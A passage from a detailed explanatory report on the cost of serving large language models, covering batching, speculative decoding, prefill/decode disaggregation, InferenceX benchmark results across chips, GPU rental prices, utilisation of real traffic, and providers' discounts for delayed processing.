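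Mazurek and Schreiber estimate that expert parallelism generates about nine times as much traffic as tensor parallelism, the older method of splitting every matrix across the chips. Erdil thinks expert parallelism needs far less traffic. The disagreement is mostly about scale. With expert parallelism, traffic stops growing once there are more chips than active experts, while with tensor parallelism it keeps rising. Mazurek and Schreiber acknowledge that tensor parallelism can be the better choice on one or two servers.

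Uneven demand for experts also slows each step, because the step lasts until the busiest chip finishes. Operators therefore keep spare copies of popular experts. In one test of DeepSeek-V3, the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, spread the 256 original experts and 32 spare copies over 72 chips.

In Erdil's fuller model, DeepSeek-V3 runs on 54 H100s with a batch of 247 and costs $1.10 per million output tokens, while Llama 3 70B at 8 bits runs on seven H100s with a batch of 136 and costs $0.27. To host DeepSeek-V3 efficiently, a company would need enough customers to keep 54 chips busy. Real costs are likely to be higher than ideal figures like these. Mazurek and Schreiber's model overestimated performance by a wide margin until they added correction factors, including a factor of two for memory speed.

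Newer models use an even smaller share of their parameters. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 1 in 33, compared with 1 in 18 for DeepSeek-V3. That would nearly double the best batch size, but DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits, which roughly halves the data read from memory and offsets the difference.

### What speed costs

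The 186 users in the Llama example each receive 42 tokens a second. To serve each user faster on the same chips, an operator has to shorten the step by reading less data, which it can do only by batching fewer requests.

| Requests in the batch | Speed per user, tokens per second | Ideal cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 42 | $0.57 |
| 43 | 105 | $0.99 |
| 14 | 151 | $2.10 |
| 1 | 188 | $23.66 |

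The first increase in speed makes output 2.5 times as fast for users at 1.7 times the cost, but the last increase, from 151 to 188 tokens a second, multiplies the cost by eleven.

The operator could also add chips, but the delay from exchanging partial results grows with their number. Erdil first sets this out in a simplified model for short contexts, in which each layer needs four exchanges:

time per step = 4 × layers × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

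Here n is the number of chips, and pN/B is the time one chip would take to read all the parameters. The first term is the network delay, which rises with n, and the second is the reading time, which falls as n rises. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, eight H100s would give each user about 156 tokens a second, and 26 would give about 235. Adding chips beyond 26 makes the model slower, so 64 would give only about 195.

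In this simplified model, serving at the highest speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest serving. Erdil calls that result unrealistic because the model assumes that the network takes no longer to carry more data. On a real network, a large batch produces enough traffic to slow the step, so fast serving also requires a smaller batch. In Erdil's fuller model, Llama 3 70B at 8 bits reaches at most 189 tokens a second, with 24 H100s serving a single request. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $70 per million tokens, or about 260 times the $0.27 it costs when seven chips give each request 107 tokens a second.

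How far to go along this curve is a commercial decision. Erdil assumes that a token's value to a customer rises with roughly the cube of its speed, because this matched the speeds and prices that hosting companies offered in 2024. Under this rule, a customer would pay eight times as much per token for twice the speed, and almost 16 times as much for 2.5 times the speed.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic launched fast mode for Opus 4.6 at six times the standard price, or $150 per million output tokens, for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists the same speed-up for Opus 5.5 at $40, double the standard price, as with Fable 5.2. Either fast serving had become much cheaper relative to standard serving, or much of the original premium was profit. Anthropic describes the mode only as the same model in a faster configuration, but the Llama example suggests that doubling the price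 could cover a provider's extra cost of running a smaller batch.

Customers expect a minimum speed even from standard service. Mazurek and Schreiber calculate how large a batch each cluster could run while giving every user at least 20 tokens a second, which hosting companies typically promise. They found the limits surprisingly tight, especially for small clusters, which gives large operators a cost advantage.

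### Separating prefill from decode

Splitting long prompts into chunks keeps them from holding up other users' responses, but reduces total output by 5 to 15 percent on mixed workloads, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026). Disaggregated serving instead runs prefill and decode on separate chips, so the operator can choose the number and type of chips, and the batch size, for each stage. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this the industry standard and names Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among its users.

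*From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) collects the large gains reported for early research systems. In one cluster design, Splitwise handled 1.4 times the traffic at 20 percent lower cost, or 43 percent less per request. DistServe served up to 7.4 times as many requests within set time limits, a measure that reflects delays more than the cost of a token. The paper cautions that separation doesn't raise output by itself, and that the gains also came from better batching, routing and choice of hardware.

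Separation can also waste hardware. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested it with one prefill instance and one decode instance on reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Performance got worse because the prefill chips sat largely idle while the decode chips were overloaded. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated eight models. Separating the stages reduced the system's output when prompts were as short as responses or shorter, but it helped seven of the eight models when prompts were much longer than responses. Coding agents usually send far more than they receive, but cached input skips prefill, so whether separation helps them depends on the ratio of new input to output.

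Transferring caches also takes time. Sending a 2.68-gigabyte cache takes 54 milliseconds over a single 50-gigabyte-per-second link, or about 7 if eight chips each send their share in parallel. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning simulation, found that separating prefill from decode cut costs by 35 to 46 percent but made users wait longer for the first token, which ruled it out for an operator that promised a first token within 100 milliseconds. The cheapest arrangement in the simulation used older A100 chips for prefill and the more expensive H100s for decode.

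### Speculative decoding

Ordinary decoding produces one token per request for each reading of the parameters and caches. Speculative decoding produces several. In the version Erdil describes, it works like this:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model processes all four in a single step, much as it would process input, and calculates how probable it would have made each one.
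3. The system always accepts a draft token that the large model finds at least as probable as the draft model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two figures.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining draft tokens, draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, and starts again.

The procedure gives each possible text the same probability as the large model alone would, so in principle it does not reduce quality. If the large model accepts 80 percent of draft tokens, drafting four tokens yields about three tokens per step. In the example with 186 requests, that would cut the ideal cost from $0.57 to about $0.19, not counting the cost of running the draft model and storing its cache. Checking four tokens per request would take about 15 of the step's 24 milliseconds, so the arithmetic would fit in time that the chips now spend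 waiting for memory.

An operator can use speculative decoding to increase speed instead of reducing cost. In Erdil's model, it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

Measured gains are smaller and shrink as the batch grows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several methods in vLLM on H100s. With EAGLE, which adds small drafting layers to the main model, Llama 3 70B produced 1.96 times as many tokens per second for a single request and 1.72 times as many at a batch of 32. An 8-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 1.73 times at a batch of one to 1.21 times at a batch of 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a sharper decline for coding agents, from more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding at a batch of one to slower than ordinary decoding when the maximum batch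 exceeded 32.

The gain shrinks because drafting and checking use arithmetic capacity that small batches leave idle. A large batch of short conversations leaves little idle capacity, so every rejected token displaces useful work. The 186 long conversations leave much more, so how much useful work a rejected draft displaces depends on context length as well as batch size.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a version of speculative decoding introduced in *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It drafts five tokens at once, estimates how likely each is to survive checking, and varies how many the large model checks with how busy the system is. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that under heavy load even a single draft token can slow a server down, and recommends switching speculative decoding off at such times. Speculative decoding therefore saves the most in quiet hours, when batches are small and each token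 would otherwise cost the most to produce.

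## What benchmarks measure on different chips

Real systems cost several times more per token than the ideal formulas predict. Engineers measure the gap by running a model on real chips and counting the tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, publishes a large and widely used benchmark of this kind called InferenceX. The benchmark covers open-weight models, because outsiders can't install a closed model on their own chips.

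### How InferenceX works

In the standard test, described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, a program sends a model unrelated prompts of about 8,000 tokens and asks for about 1,000 tokens in return. It keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, called the concurrency, then repeats the run with a higher number. Each run measures the speed per user and the throughput, which is the number of tokens one chip processes per second. The results form a curve like the one in the Llama example, with throughput falling as speed per user rises. For one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput from about 5,900 tokens a second per chip to 200.

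SemiAnalysis repeats the test with different serving programs, number formats and numbers of linked chips, and takes the best result at each speed. It publishes the scripts and logs, so anyone with the same hardware can rerun a test. To get the cost per token, it divides a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens the chip processes in an hour. For example, an H200 serving DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second per user processes 982 tokens a second, or 3.5 million an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's cost at $1.22 an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.34.

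Input makes up eight of every nine of those tokens in this test, so the $0.34 averages cheap input with expensive output and is not comparable with a provider's output price. Assigning the whole cost to the output would give about $3.10 per million output tokens.

### DeepSeek R1 on four chips

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model with the same design and size (671 billion parameters) as DeepSeek-V3. The table gives results from four SemiAnalysis pages: *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI300X*. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, the B300 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and the MI300X is made by Nvidia's rival AMD. The last column combines the same hourly cost with the highest throughput SemiAnalysis recorded in any configuration.

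| Chip | Cost per chip-hour | Tokens per second per chip, at 50 per user | Cost per million tokens, at 50 per user | Cost per million tokens, at 100 per user | Peak tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | 74 | $4.38 | $12.64 | 1,376 | $0.24 |
| MI300X | $0.95 | 240 | $1.10 | not reached | 892 | $0.30 |
| B300 | $2.26 | 1,779 | $0.35 | $0.51 | 15,868 | $0.04 |
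| H200 | $1.22 | 982 | $0.34 | $1.36 | 2,965 | $0.11 |

At 50 tokens a second per user, a token costs 13 times as much on the H100 as on the H200, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed and the H200's memory is only 43 percent faster. Memory size probably explains part of the gap. A typical server of eight H200s has room for R1's parameters and a good deal of KV cache. R1 doesn't fit on eight H100s, so it has to run across several servers with slower links between them. At 50 tokens a second, each decode step can last only 20 milliseconds, and slow exchanges between chips use up much of that time.

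But much of the gap comes from the configuration. The H100's peak throughput is more than 18 times its throughput at 50 tokens a second per user. At 50, the MI300X costs a quarter as much per token as the H100, but at peak the H100 is cheaper. The B300 and H200 cost about the same at 50, but the H200 costs 2.7 times as much at 100. SemiAnalysis tested 161 configurations on the H200 and only 15 on the MI300X, all with one serving program, so the MI300X figure is less likely to be the best the chip can do.

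SemiAnalysis also gives a lower figure for the H100 in *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*: $0.59 per million tokens at 54 tokens a second per user, with the same hourly cost, prompt length and number format. That is less than a seventh of $4.38, at a slightly higher speed. The $4.38 comes from runs in February 2026, so the lower figure might come from later runs with better software.

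Differences in how SemiAnalysis counts chips could also contribute. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, when a system runs prefill and decode on separate chips, the benchmark divides by the number of prefill chips or decode chips instead of the total. This makes such systems look cheaper than systems that do both jobs on the same chips. Anyone who quotes an InferenceX figure as the cost of serving R1 on an H100 should therefore include the date, speed and configuration.

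### The SGLang team's test on 96 H100s

DeepSeek has published throughput figures for its own serving system that far exceed what most outsiders achieved with its models. The developers of the serving program SGLang tried to reproduce the system on 12 rented servers with eight H100s each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, with 2,000-token prompts, each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second in prefill or generated 22,300 output tokens a second in decode.

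DeepSeek's published profile of its running system shows 62,713 input tokens a second per server with 4,096-token prompts. SGLang reached 50,302 under similar conditions, and 59,337 when its team simulated a perfectly even spread of work across the model's experts. In decode, SGLang came within 7 percent of DeepSeek's 18,598 output tokens a second. The decode test was partly simulated because SGLang couldn't yet run DeepSeek's form of speculative decoding efficiently. The team inserted dummy work to imitate the method's delays and assumed that the model would accept 70 percent of the drafted tokens. The results still make it unlikely that DeepSeek invented its throughput figures.

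On the same servers, SGLang generated about five times as many output tokens with expert parallelism as with tensor parallelism, mainly because each chip held fewer parameters and had room for a batch four times as large. Copying and rearranging the busiest experts multiplied decode throughput by 2.5. The team based the arrangement on data that resembled the test traffic, and an operator facing changing requests could not match the arrangement to its traffic as well.

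LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's API price at the time. This estimate implies a rent of $2 per chip-hour and covers only the decode chips. At the same rent, input costs about $0.085 per million tokens, so a request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens would cost about $0.10 per million tokens overall. At SemiAnalysis's $1.17 per chip-hour, it would cost under $0.06 per million, compared with $4.38 in the InferenceX test.

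The main reason for this gap is speed. Each decode chip in the SGLang test served 256 conversations at once, and each user received about 10 tokens a second after waiting two to five seconds for the first. The prompts were also shorter. The team tested each stage separately and assumed the other would always keep up, which makes the result look better. Even so, $0.20 is ten times the ideal floor of about $0.02 for this model.

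vLLM's developers, who run another open-source project, also report high throughput on Nvidia's older chips, with a sustained 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for DeepSeek's models on a cluster of several servers.

### Rack-scale systems, TPUs and Trainium

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, each link 72 Blackwell chips in one cabinet, where they can exchange data at speeds that older systems reached only within a server. This helps mixture-of-experts models, which generate a lot of traffic between chips. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, serving DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens a second per user costs $0.082 per million tokens on the GB200 system and $0.59 on the H100, about seven times as much. At that speed, the GB200 system handled about 1,550 requests at once and the H100 system about 95. At 100 tokens a second per user, the costs are $0.11 and $2.18.

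Other groups have reported similar results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens a second per chip, 4.8 times the H100 figure. At SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, which are 59 percent higher for the GB200, each output token costs about a third as much as on the H100. That test used 4-bit parameters. With 8-bit parameters, each GB200 chip produced 9,087 tokens a second, about a third fewer.

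In MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, the cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on 68 GB200 chips with 16,384 simultaneous requests and measured up to 6,496 output tokens a second per chip. Each user received about 27 tokens a second.

Rack-scale systems lose their cost advantage at very high speeds per user. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, serving the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on ordinary B300 servers, $2.10 on the GB300 rack and $5.92 on the GB200 rack. At that speed each batch is small, so there is probably too little work to spread over a rack's 72 chips.

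Only preliminary results were available in 2026 for Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, analysed tests that CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack. SemiAnalysis had not verified the results. Rubin costs nearly twice as much per hour as the GB200, but its output tokens were about 1.5 times cheaper at up to 100 tokens a second per user and three times cheaper at 200. Compared with the GB200's 2025 results, Rubin was nearly eight times cheaper at 150 tokens a second. This gap is larger mostly because a year of software improvements had since made the GB200 cheaper to run.

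NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a cost per token up to 35 times lower than the GB300's on a newer test. SemiAnalysis's review is still pending. An "up to" figure is the ratio at the most favourable speed, so it is a poor guide to the average saving.

Google's TPUs compete directly with Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic has committed to using more than a million TPUs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) contains the first outside measurements of the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood. The tests ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. At 100 tokens a second per user, inference cost $0.181 per million tokens on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

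The test excluded methods that Google's public software didn't yet support well, including speculative decoding and separate prefill chips. Ibarra and colleagues found that a GB300 rack with separate prefill was about 30 percent better per dollar over the middle of the range. Ironwood also can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's chips keep their lead in that format, though using it somewhat lowers the quality of the answers.

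OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's racks at peak throughput. SemiAnalysis ran the benchmark in the lab with OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI gives no cost per hour and planned to start using the chip only at the end of 2026, so the chip had little bearing on the cost of tokens sold before then.

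Amazon's Trainium3 has no comparable results. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis promised to add the chip to InferenceX that year, but it was still missing from the benchmark's chip list late in the year. Amazon writes that customers have cut training costs by up to 50 percent with Trainium and that its model-hosting service already runs customers' requests on Trainium3, but neither claim includes a cost per token.

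### What a chip-hour costs

All of these costs per token are proportional to the chip's hourly cost, which varies by more than the difference between chips in many comparisons. SemiAnalysis's $1.17 an hour for an H100 is the cost to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, that owns the chip. It covers the purchase, the data centre and the electricity, and depends on how many years the owner expects the chip to last. SemiAnalysis also gives $1.55 for a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips, and $1.78 for retail customers. At these higher rates, the H100's cost at 50 tokens a second per user rises from $4.38 to $5.81 and $6.67 respectively.

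Market rents in 2026 were higher than any of these. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides the market into three parts by the length of the contract:

- For rentals of less than three months, providers set a fixed price and change it only occasionally, when too many of their chips are idle or none are left.
- Contracts of three months to about three years make up the middle of the market. The one-year price responds fastest to shortages.
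- AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years, often for tens of thousands of chips at once, and increasingly pay more than 20 percent in advance.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants each month to estimate the price of a one-year H100 contract. The price rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to more than $2 by late January 2026 and $2.35 in March, as coding agents and open-weight models increased demand. Most observers had expected newer chips to make the H100 cheaper. SemiAnalysis also helps AI developers find chips to rent, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

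Short rentals cost even more. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists the company's own rate as $3.49 an hour from October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $5.97 for capacity blocks reserved and prepaid on Amazon's cloud. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* puts most single-chip rentals between $2 and $7 an hour and the most expensive eight-chip servers at about $12.29 per chip. The table applies these rates to the decode throughput measured in the SGLang test, about 2,785 output tokens a second per H100.

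| How the operator obtains the H100 | Cost per chip-hour | Cost per million output tokens, decode chips only |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by a hyperscaler | $1.17 | $0.12 |
| One-year contract from October 2025 | $1.70 | $0.17 |
| One-year contract from March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.23 |
| Jarvislabs, on demand | $3.49 | $0.35 |
| Amazon, prepaid block | $5.97 | $0.60 |
| Most expensive on-demand servers | $12.29 | $1.23 |

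The same measured throughput gives costs that differ by a factor of ten. At the time of the test, DeepSeek's API charged about $1 per million output tokens, which is well above most of these costs but below the last one. An outsider renting chips at the highest on-demand rate could therefore conclude that DeepSeek was selling below cost, while an operator with a long contract would find a wide margin.

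A company that uses its own chips gives up the rent they could earn, which further complicates the comparison. In March 2026, a hyperscaler whose H100 cost it $1.17 an hour could have rented it out for about $2.35. If it sold output tokens at $0.15 per million, it would cover its own cost of $0.12 per million but earn less than by renting out the chip. Google faces the same choice with its TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour, and their comparison implies about $1.21 for an outside buyer.

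### What the benchmarks leave out

InferenceX keeps requests in progress throughout each run, so its cost per token assumes the chip is busy for every hour the operator pays for. Real traffic varies over the day, and idle chips still cost money. Even when busy, real systems run below their best laboratory results. LMSYS notes that DeepSeek's production service handled 32,206 input tokens a second per server, about half the rate in DeepSeek's own profile, and 14,800 output tokens a second, 80 percent of the profile's rate.

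The fixed-length test also sends a new prompt every time, so no request can use cached input, which makes up most of the input that coding agents send. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, including the pauses while the agent runs other programs. In runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. NVIDIA reports that InferenceX has since moved the fixed-length test into "maintenance mode".

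The newer test, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, gives a cost of $0.011 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B300 at 50 tokens a second per user. That is about a thirtieth of the cost of the much smaller R1 on the same chip. Most of those tokens are cached input, so the figure is a poor estimate of the cost of a million output tokens.

How much of the cache a system reuses also depends on its memory and on where it sends each request. In one AgentX run, a B300 server reused 91 percent of its input from cache in the chips' own memory. A B200 server, which has less memory, reused 73 percent while serving about half as many sessions. In a test of another model on a GB200 system, requests often reached a chip that didn't hold the conversation's cache, so the system reused only 29 percent of its input when it could have reused 96 percent.

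Benchmarks can test only substitutes for closed models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Claude Fable 5, which they place in the same size range. In the AgentX test at 50 tokens a second per user, Kimi K3 cost $0.114 per million tokens on the GB200 rack and a third of that, $0.038, on the next version of the system, the GB300 rack.

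## Idle hardware, uneven demand and discounts for waiting

Benchmarks are run on busy chips. In a real service, utilisation (the share of paid-for capacity that does useful work) can affect the cost of a token as much as the choice of chip.

### Dividing by the share in use

Suppose a chip costs H dollars an hour and can produce T million tokens an hour when it has all the requests it can handle. If customers use only a share u of that capacity, the operator still pays H, so

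cost per million tokens = H / (u × T)

H/T is the cost at full load, and the actual cost is H/T divided by utilisation, u. In the SGLang team's test, each H100 generated about 2,785 output tokens a second, or 241 million a day. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs $0.20 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost for the same chip at lower utilisation. Both the table and the $0.20 figure count only the decode chips.

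| Share of capacity used | Output tokens per chip per day | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the full-load cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 241 million | $0.20 | 1 |
| 90% | 217 million | $0.22 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 120 million | $0.40 | 2 |
| 20% | 48 million | $1.00 | 5 |

DeepSeek charged about $1 per million output tokens at the time of the test. At that price, an operator with the same throughput would have had an 80 percent margin after paying rent on its decode chips if the chips were always full, and no margin if customers used only a fifth of their capacity.

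Utilisation here means the share of time that customers' requests fill the chips, which is different from how busy the arithmetic units are while the chips are full. In the Llama 3 70B example with 186 long conversations, the chips' memory is full, but the arithmetic units work only 16 percent of the time. The cost of $0.57 per million tokens already includes their idle time, so dividing it by 16 percent would count that time twice. If customers fill the chips only half the time, the cost doubles to $1.14.

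A chip running a half-empty batch can look fully used. With short conversations, a chip that decodes 64 requests at once works constantly but produces only about half as many tokens as it would with 128. For calculating cost, u is the output that customers buy as a share of what the same chips could have produced at an acceptable speed.

### What real traffic looks like

Several groups have published traces, which are logs of the times and lengths of real requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trace of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models between April 2025 and April 2026. The paper calls the platform CompanyX, but two of its authors work at the hosting company Chutes, and the published data carry the Chutes name.

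Traffic on the platform was highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC), especially on weekdays, and lower overnight and at weekends. Requests for most models also came in bursts. Nixon and colleagues measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by the average gap. This ratio would be about 1 if requests arrived independently at random, and it was above 1 for most models. Models with more traffic didn't necessarily have steadier demand, and many received most of their requests from relatively few users.

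Rarely used models are the hardest to serve cheaply. The platform received about 194 requests a second on average, and on some days customers used more than 400 models. Keeping a batch of 295 requests full takes about 28 new 500-token responses a second, so a single model would have needed about a seventh of the platform's traffic to keep one batch full.

*DualScale* (2026) measured how much the request rate varied over seven days in traces Microsoft released from a large inference service on its Azure cloud. The normalised variance was about 0.7 from hour to hour and up to 1.4 at the scale of a second or less. If the variance was normalised in the usual way, by the square of the average, the hourly standard deviation was about 84 percent of the average rate. An operator that rented enough chips for a load two standard deviations above average would use only about 37 percent of them on average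 over the week.

The mix of requests also changes over time. *AGFT* (2025) compares the Azure traces from 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 52.7 percent of requests balanced input and output, and 45.8 percent were mostly input. A year later the balanced share was 8.3 percent and mostly-output requests had almost disappeared, so mostly-input requests must have made up more than 90 percent. An operator that divided its chips between prefill and decode to suit the 2023 mix would have had overloaded prefill chips and idle decode chips in 2024.

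*BurstGPT* (2024) recorded traffic to OpenAI's models on Azure and found that serving systems can perform worse under real traffic than researchers' tests suggest. Nixon and colleagues count 5.29 million requests to two models over four months in *BurstGPT*, and 3.54 billion requests to 12 models in *ServeGen* (2025). *ServeGen* criticises the common practice of combining arrival times from one source with prompts from another to build a test, and models each customer's traffic separately.

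Demand is bursty partly because operators serve two kinds of customer. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) describes production traffic in which chatbots and coding agents send one or a few requests at a time, while other customers submit thousands or millions at once, for example to classify every text in a database. Customers who submit these large batches care about when the whole job is done rather than how quickly each answer comes, so an operator can delay their work until it has spare capacity.

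Operators can't run their hardware at 100 percent even when enough requests are waiting. On the Chutes platform, the time to the first token rose sharply once a model instance exceeded a certain load, especially for long prompts, although decode speed barely changed. Heavy load also reduces the benefit of cached input. When it was quiet, the platform sent one user's requests mostly to the same instance, which already held the conversation's KV cache. Under heavy load, it spread them over many instances that each kept their own cache of the same text, which left less memory for other users' conversations.

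### Why large providers can run fuller

When an operator pools independent demands, their fluctuations partly cancel out. Suppose each of a host's ten models needs one server for 10 percent of the time, at random moments. With a server for each model, utilisation is 10 percent. If any server can run any model, three servers are enough almost 99 percent of the time, and utilisation rises to 33 percent. With a hundred such models, 17 servers are enough 99 percent of the time, at 59 percent utilisation.

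Real demands are not independent, because customers in one country work and sleep at the same hours, so the gain from scale is smaller than in this example. The Chutes trace still shows some gain, because a smaller fleet was harder to load evenly. Over two months, as token volume fell, the number of instances running one DeepSeek model declined and the load on the busiest instance rose relative to the average.

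Switching a server between models takes time. Loading the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B over a single 50-gigabyte-per-second link takes about three seconds, even with no other delays. Research on pooling tries to avoid or hide this delay. Alibaba's Aegaeon, presented at an operating-systems conference in 2025, pools GPUs among many models served at the same time. *Prism* (2025) uses memory ballooning, which lets one model's share of a chip's memory grow as another's shrinks. *SageServe* (2025) forecasts demand in cloud data centres and adjusts capacity in advance. Nixon and colleagues found that a model's busy and quiet periods tend to persist, which should make such forecasts easier and allow operators to pair models that are busy at different times.

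A provider with customers on several continents can also send requests to wherever chips are idle. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 10 percent surcharge for customers who require processing in a particular region, and Anthropic charges the same to keep requests in the United States. These surcharges may cover the cost of not being able to move requests, but they could equally cover more expensive data centres or be set by what customers with legal obligations are willing to pay.

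AI developers, unlike pure hosting companies, can also use idle chips for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it according to the scores. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and it can wait until customer demand is low. *ROSE* (2026) proposes a system for running these attempts on serving chips. If a company charges the hours spent on this work to research, its serving cost per token falls, but its total spending on chips stays the same. DeepSeek's published cost estimate, for instance, includes servers only while they are serving customers.

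### Contracts that charge for empty chips

AI companies rent much of their computing under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for an agreed amount whether or not they use it all. Until such a contract ends, the marginal cost of a token on an idle chip is close to the cost of the electricity used to generate it.

Suppose the invented company with a $5 price and $23 million of monthly chip rent can serve 20 trillion tokens a month but sells only 10 trillion. A new customer offers to buy 5 trillion more at night for $2.50 per million. Although that price only equals the company's current serving cost per million tokens, the sale adds $12.5 million of revenue and only $1 million of electricity cost. Serving cost falls to $1.73 per million tokens, and the inference margin rises from 50 to 58 percent. Any price above the electricity cost of 20 cents per million tokens would have left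 the company better off than leaving the chips idle.

The result depends on who buys the discounted tokens. If the 5 trillion tokens came from existing customers who switched to the half-price offer, revenue would fall from $50 million to $37.5 million while costs stayed at $25 million, and the margin would drop to 33 percent.

The marginal cost is much higher during busy hours. Suppose the chips are already full for six hours a day, and a new customer wants tokens only in those hours. The company must rent more chips and leave them idle for the other 18. Rent is $1.15 per million tokens if a chip is always full, but $4.60 if it is used only a quarter of the time. With electricity, this customer's tokens cost $4.80 per million, 24 times as much as the night customer's on the same model and type of chip.

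A company that rents chips on a long contract has a reason to sell cheaply whenever it has chips to spare, even below its average serving cost, so a low price at such a time is not in itself evidence of a subsidy. The company still has to recover the rent from someone. Daily requests on the Chutes platform rose until late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined into early 2026, so a host with the same demand that had signed a one-year contract at the peak would have spent the winter paying for chips it didn't need.

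### What discounts for waiting reveal

Providers' published prices vary with how long a customer will wait. In OpenAI's unusually detailed price list of November 2026, the output price for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, ranges from $20 to $120 per million tokens and will reach $240 in March 2027.

| Service | Output price per million tokens | Multiple of the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
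| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | $240 | 6 |

Batch processing here means that a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. It is different from batch size, the number of requests a chip processes at once. Anthropic charges the same $20 for batch output from Claude Fable 5.2. An older Anthropic page describes batch jobs as work that "can be processed together for better efficiency".

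Customers who accept a delay could save the provider money in two ways. The provider can run their requests in quiet hours on chips that would otherwise be idle, and it can fit more requests into each decode step because the answers can be slower. In the Llama example, slowing each user from 105 to 42 tokens a second cut the ideal cost from $0.99 to $0.57, a saving of 42 percent with no change in utilisation. Cost savings alone could therefore justify a discount of half.

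The graded discounts fit the daily cycle of demand. A two-hour delay is enough to avoid a burst, and an eight-hour delay can carry a request from the working day into the evening. Sail, a small provider, gives a similar reason for its own discounts in *Completion windows*, saying that extra time lets it place work on efficient capacity.

A cheap tier can also come without a guaranteed answer. OpenAI's *Flex processing* charges batch prices, but responses are slower and OpenAI sometimes refuses requests, without charging for them. The marginal cost of these tokens should be very low, because OpenAI can refuse requests whenever it has no spare chips. OpenAI is now winding the service down and adding no new models to it, perhaps because it has less spare capacity to sell, or perhaps to simplify its price list.

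An OpenAI price list from September 2026 gives the same 50% batch discount on output tokens for every model from GPT-5 nano, at $0.40 per million, to GPT-5.5 pro, at $180. Providers are unlikely to save exactly the same proportion on models that differ so much in size. Half price looks like an industry convention that providers can afford, and it doesn't measure what they save when users wait.

Offering batch requests at half price doesn't prove that the standard price is above serving cost. If a company isn't knowingly losing money on batch requests, half the list price must exceed the marginal cost of serving them. But if those requests run on chips that would otherwise be idle, that could be true even if the list price didn't cover the chips' rent.

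### DeepSeek's office hours

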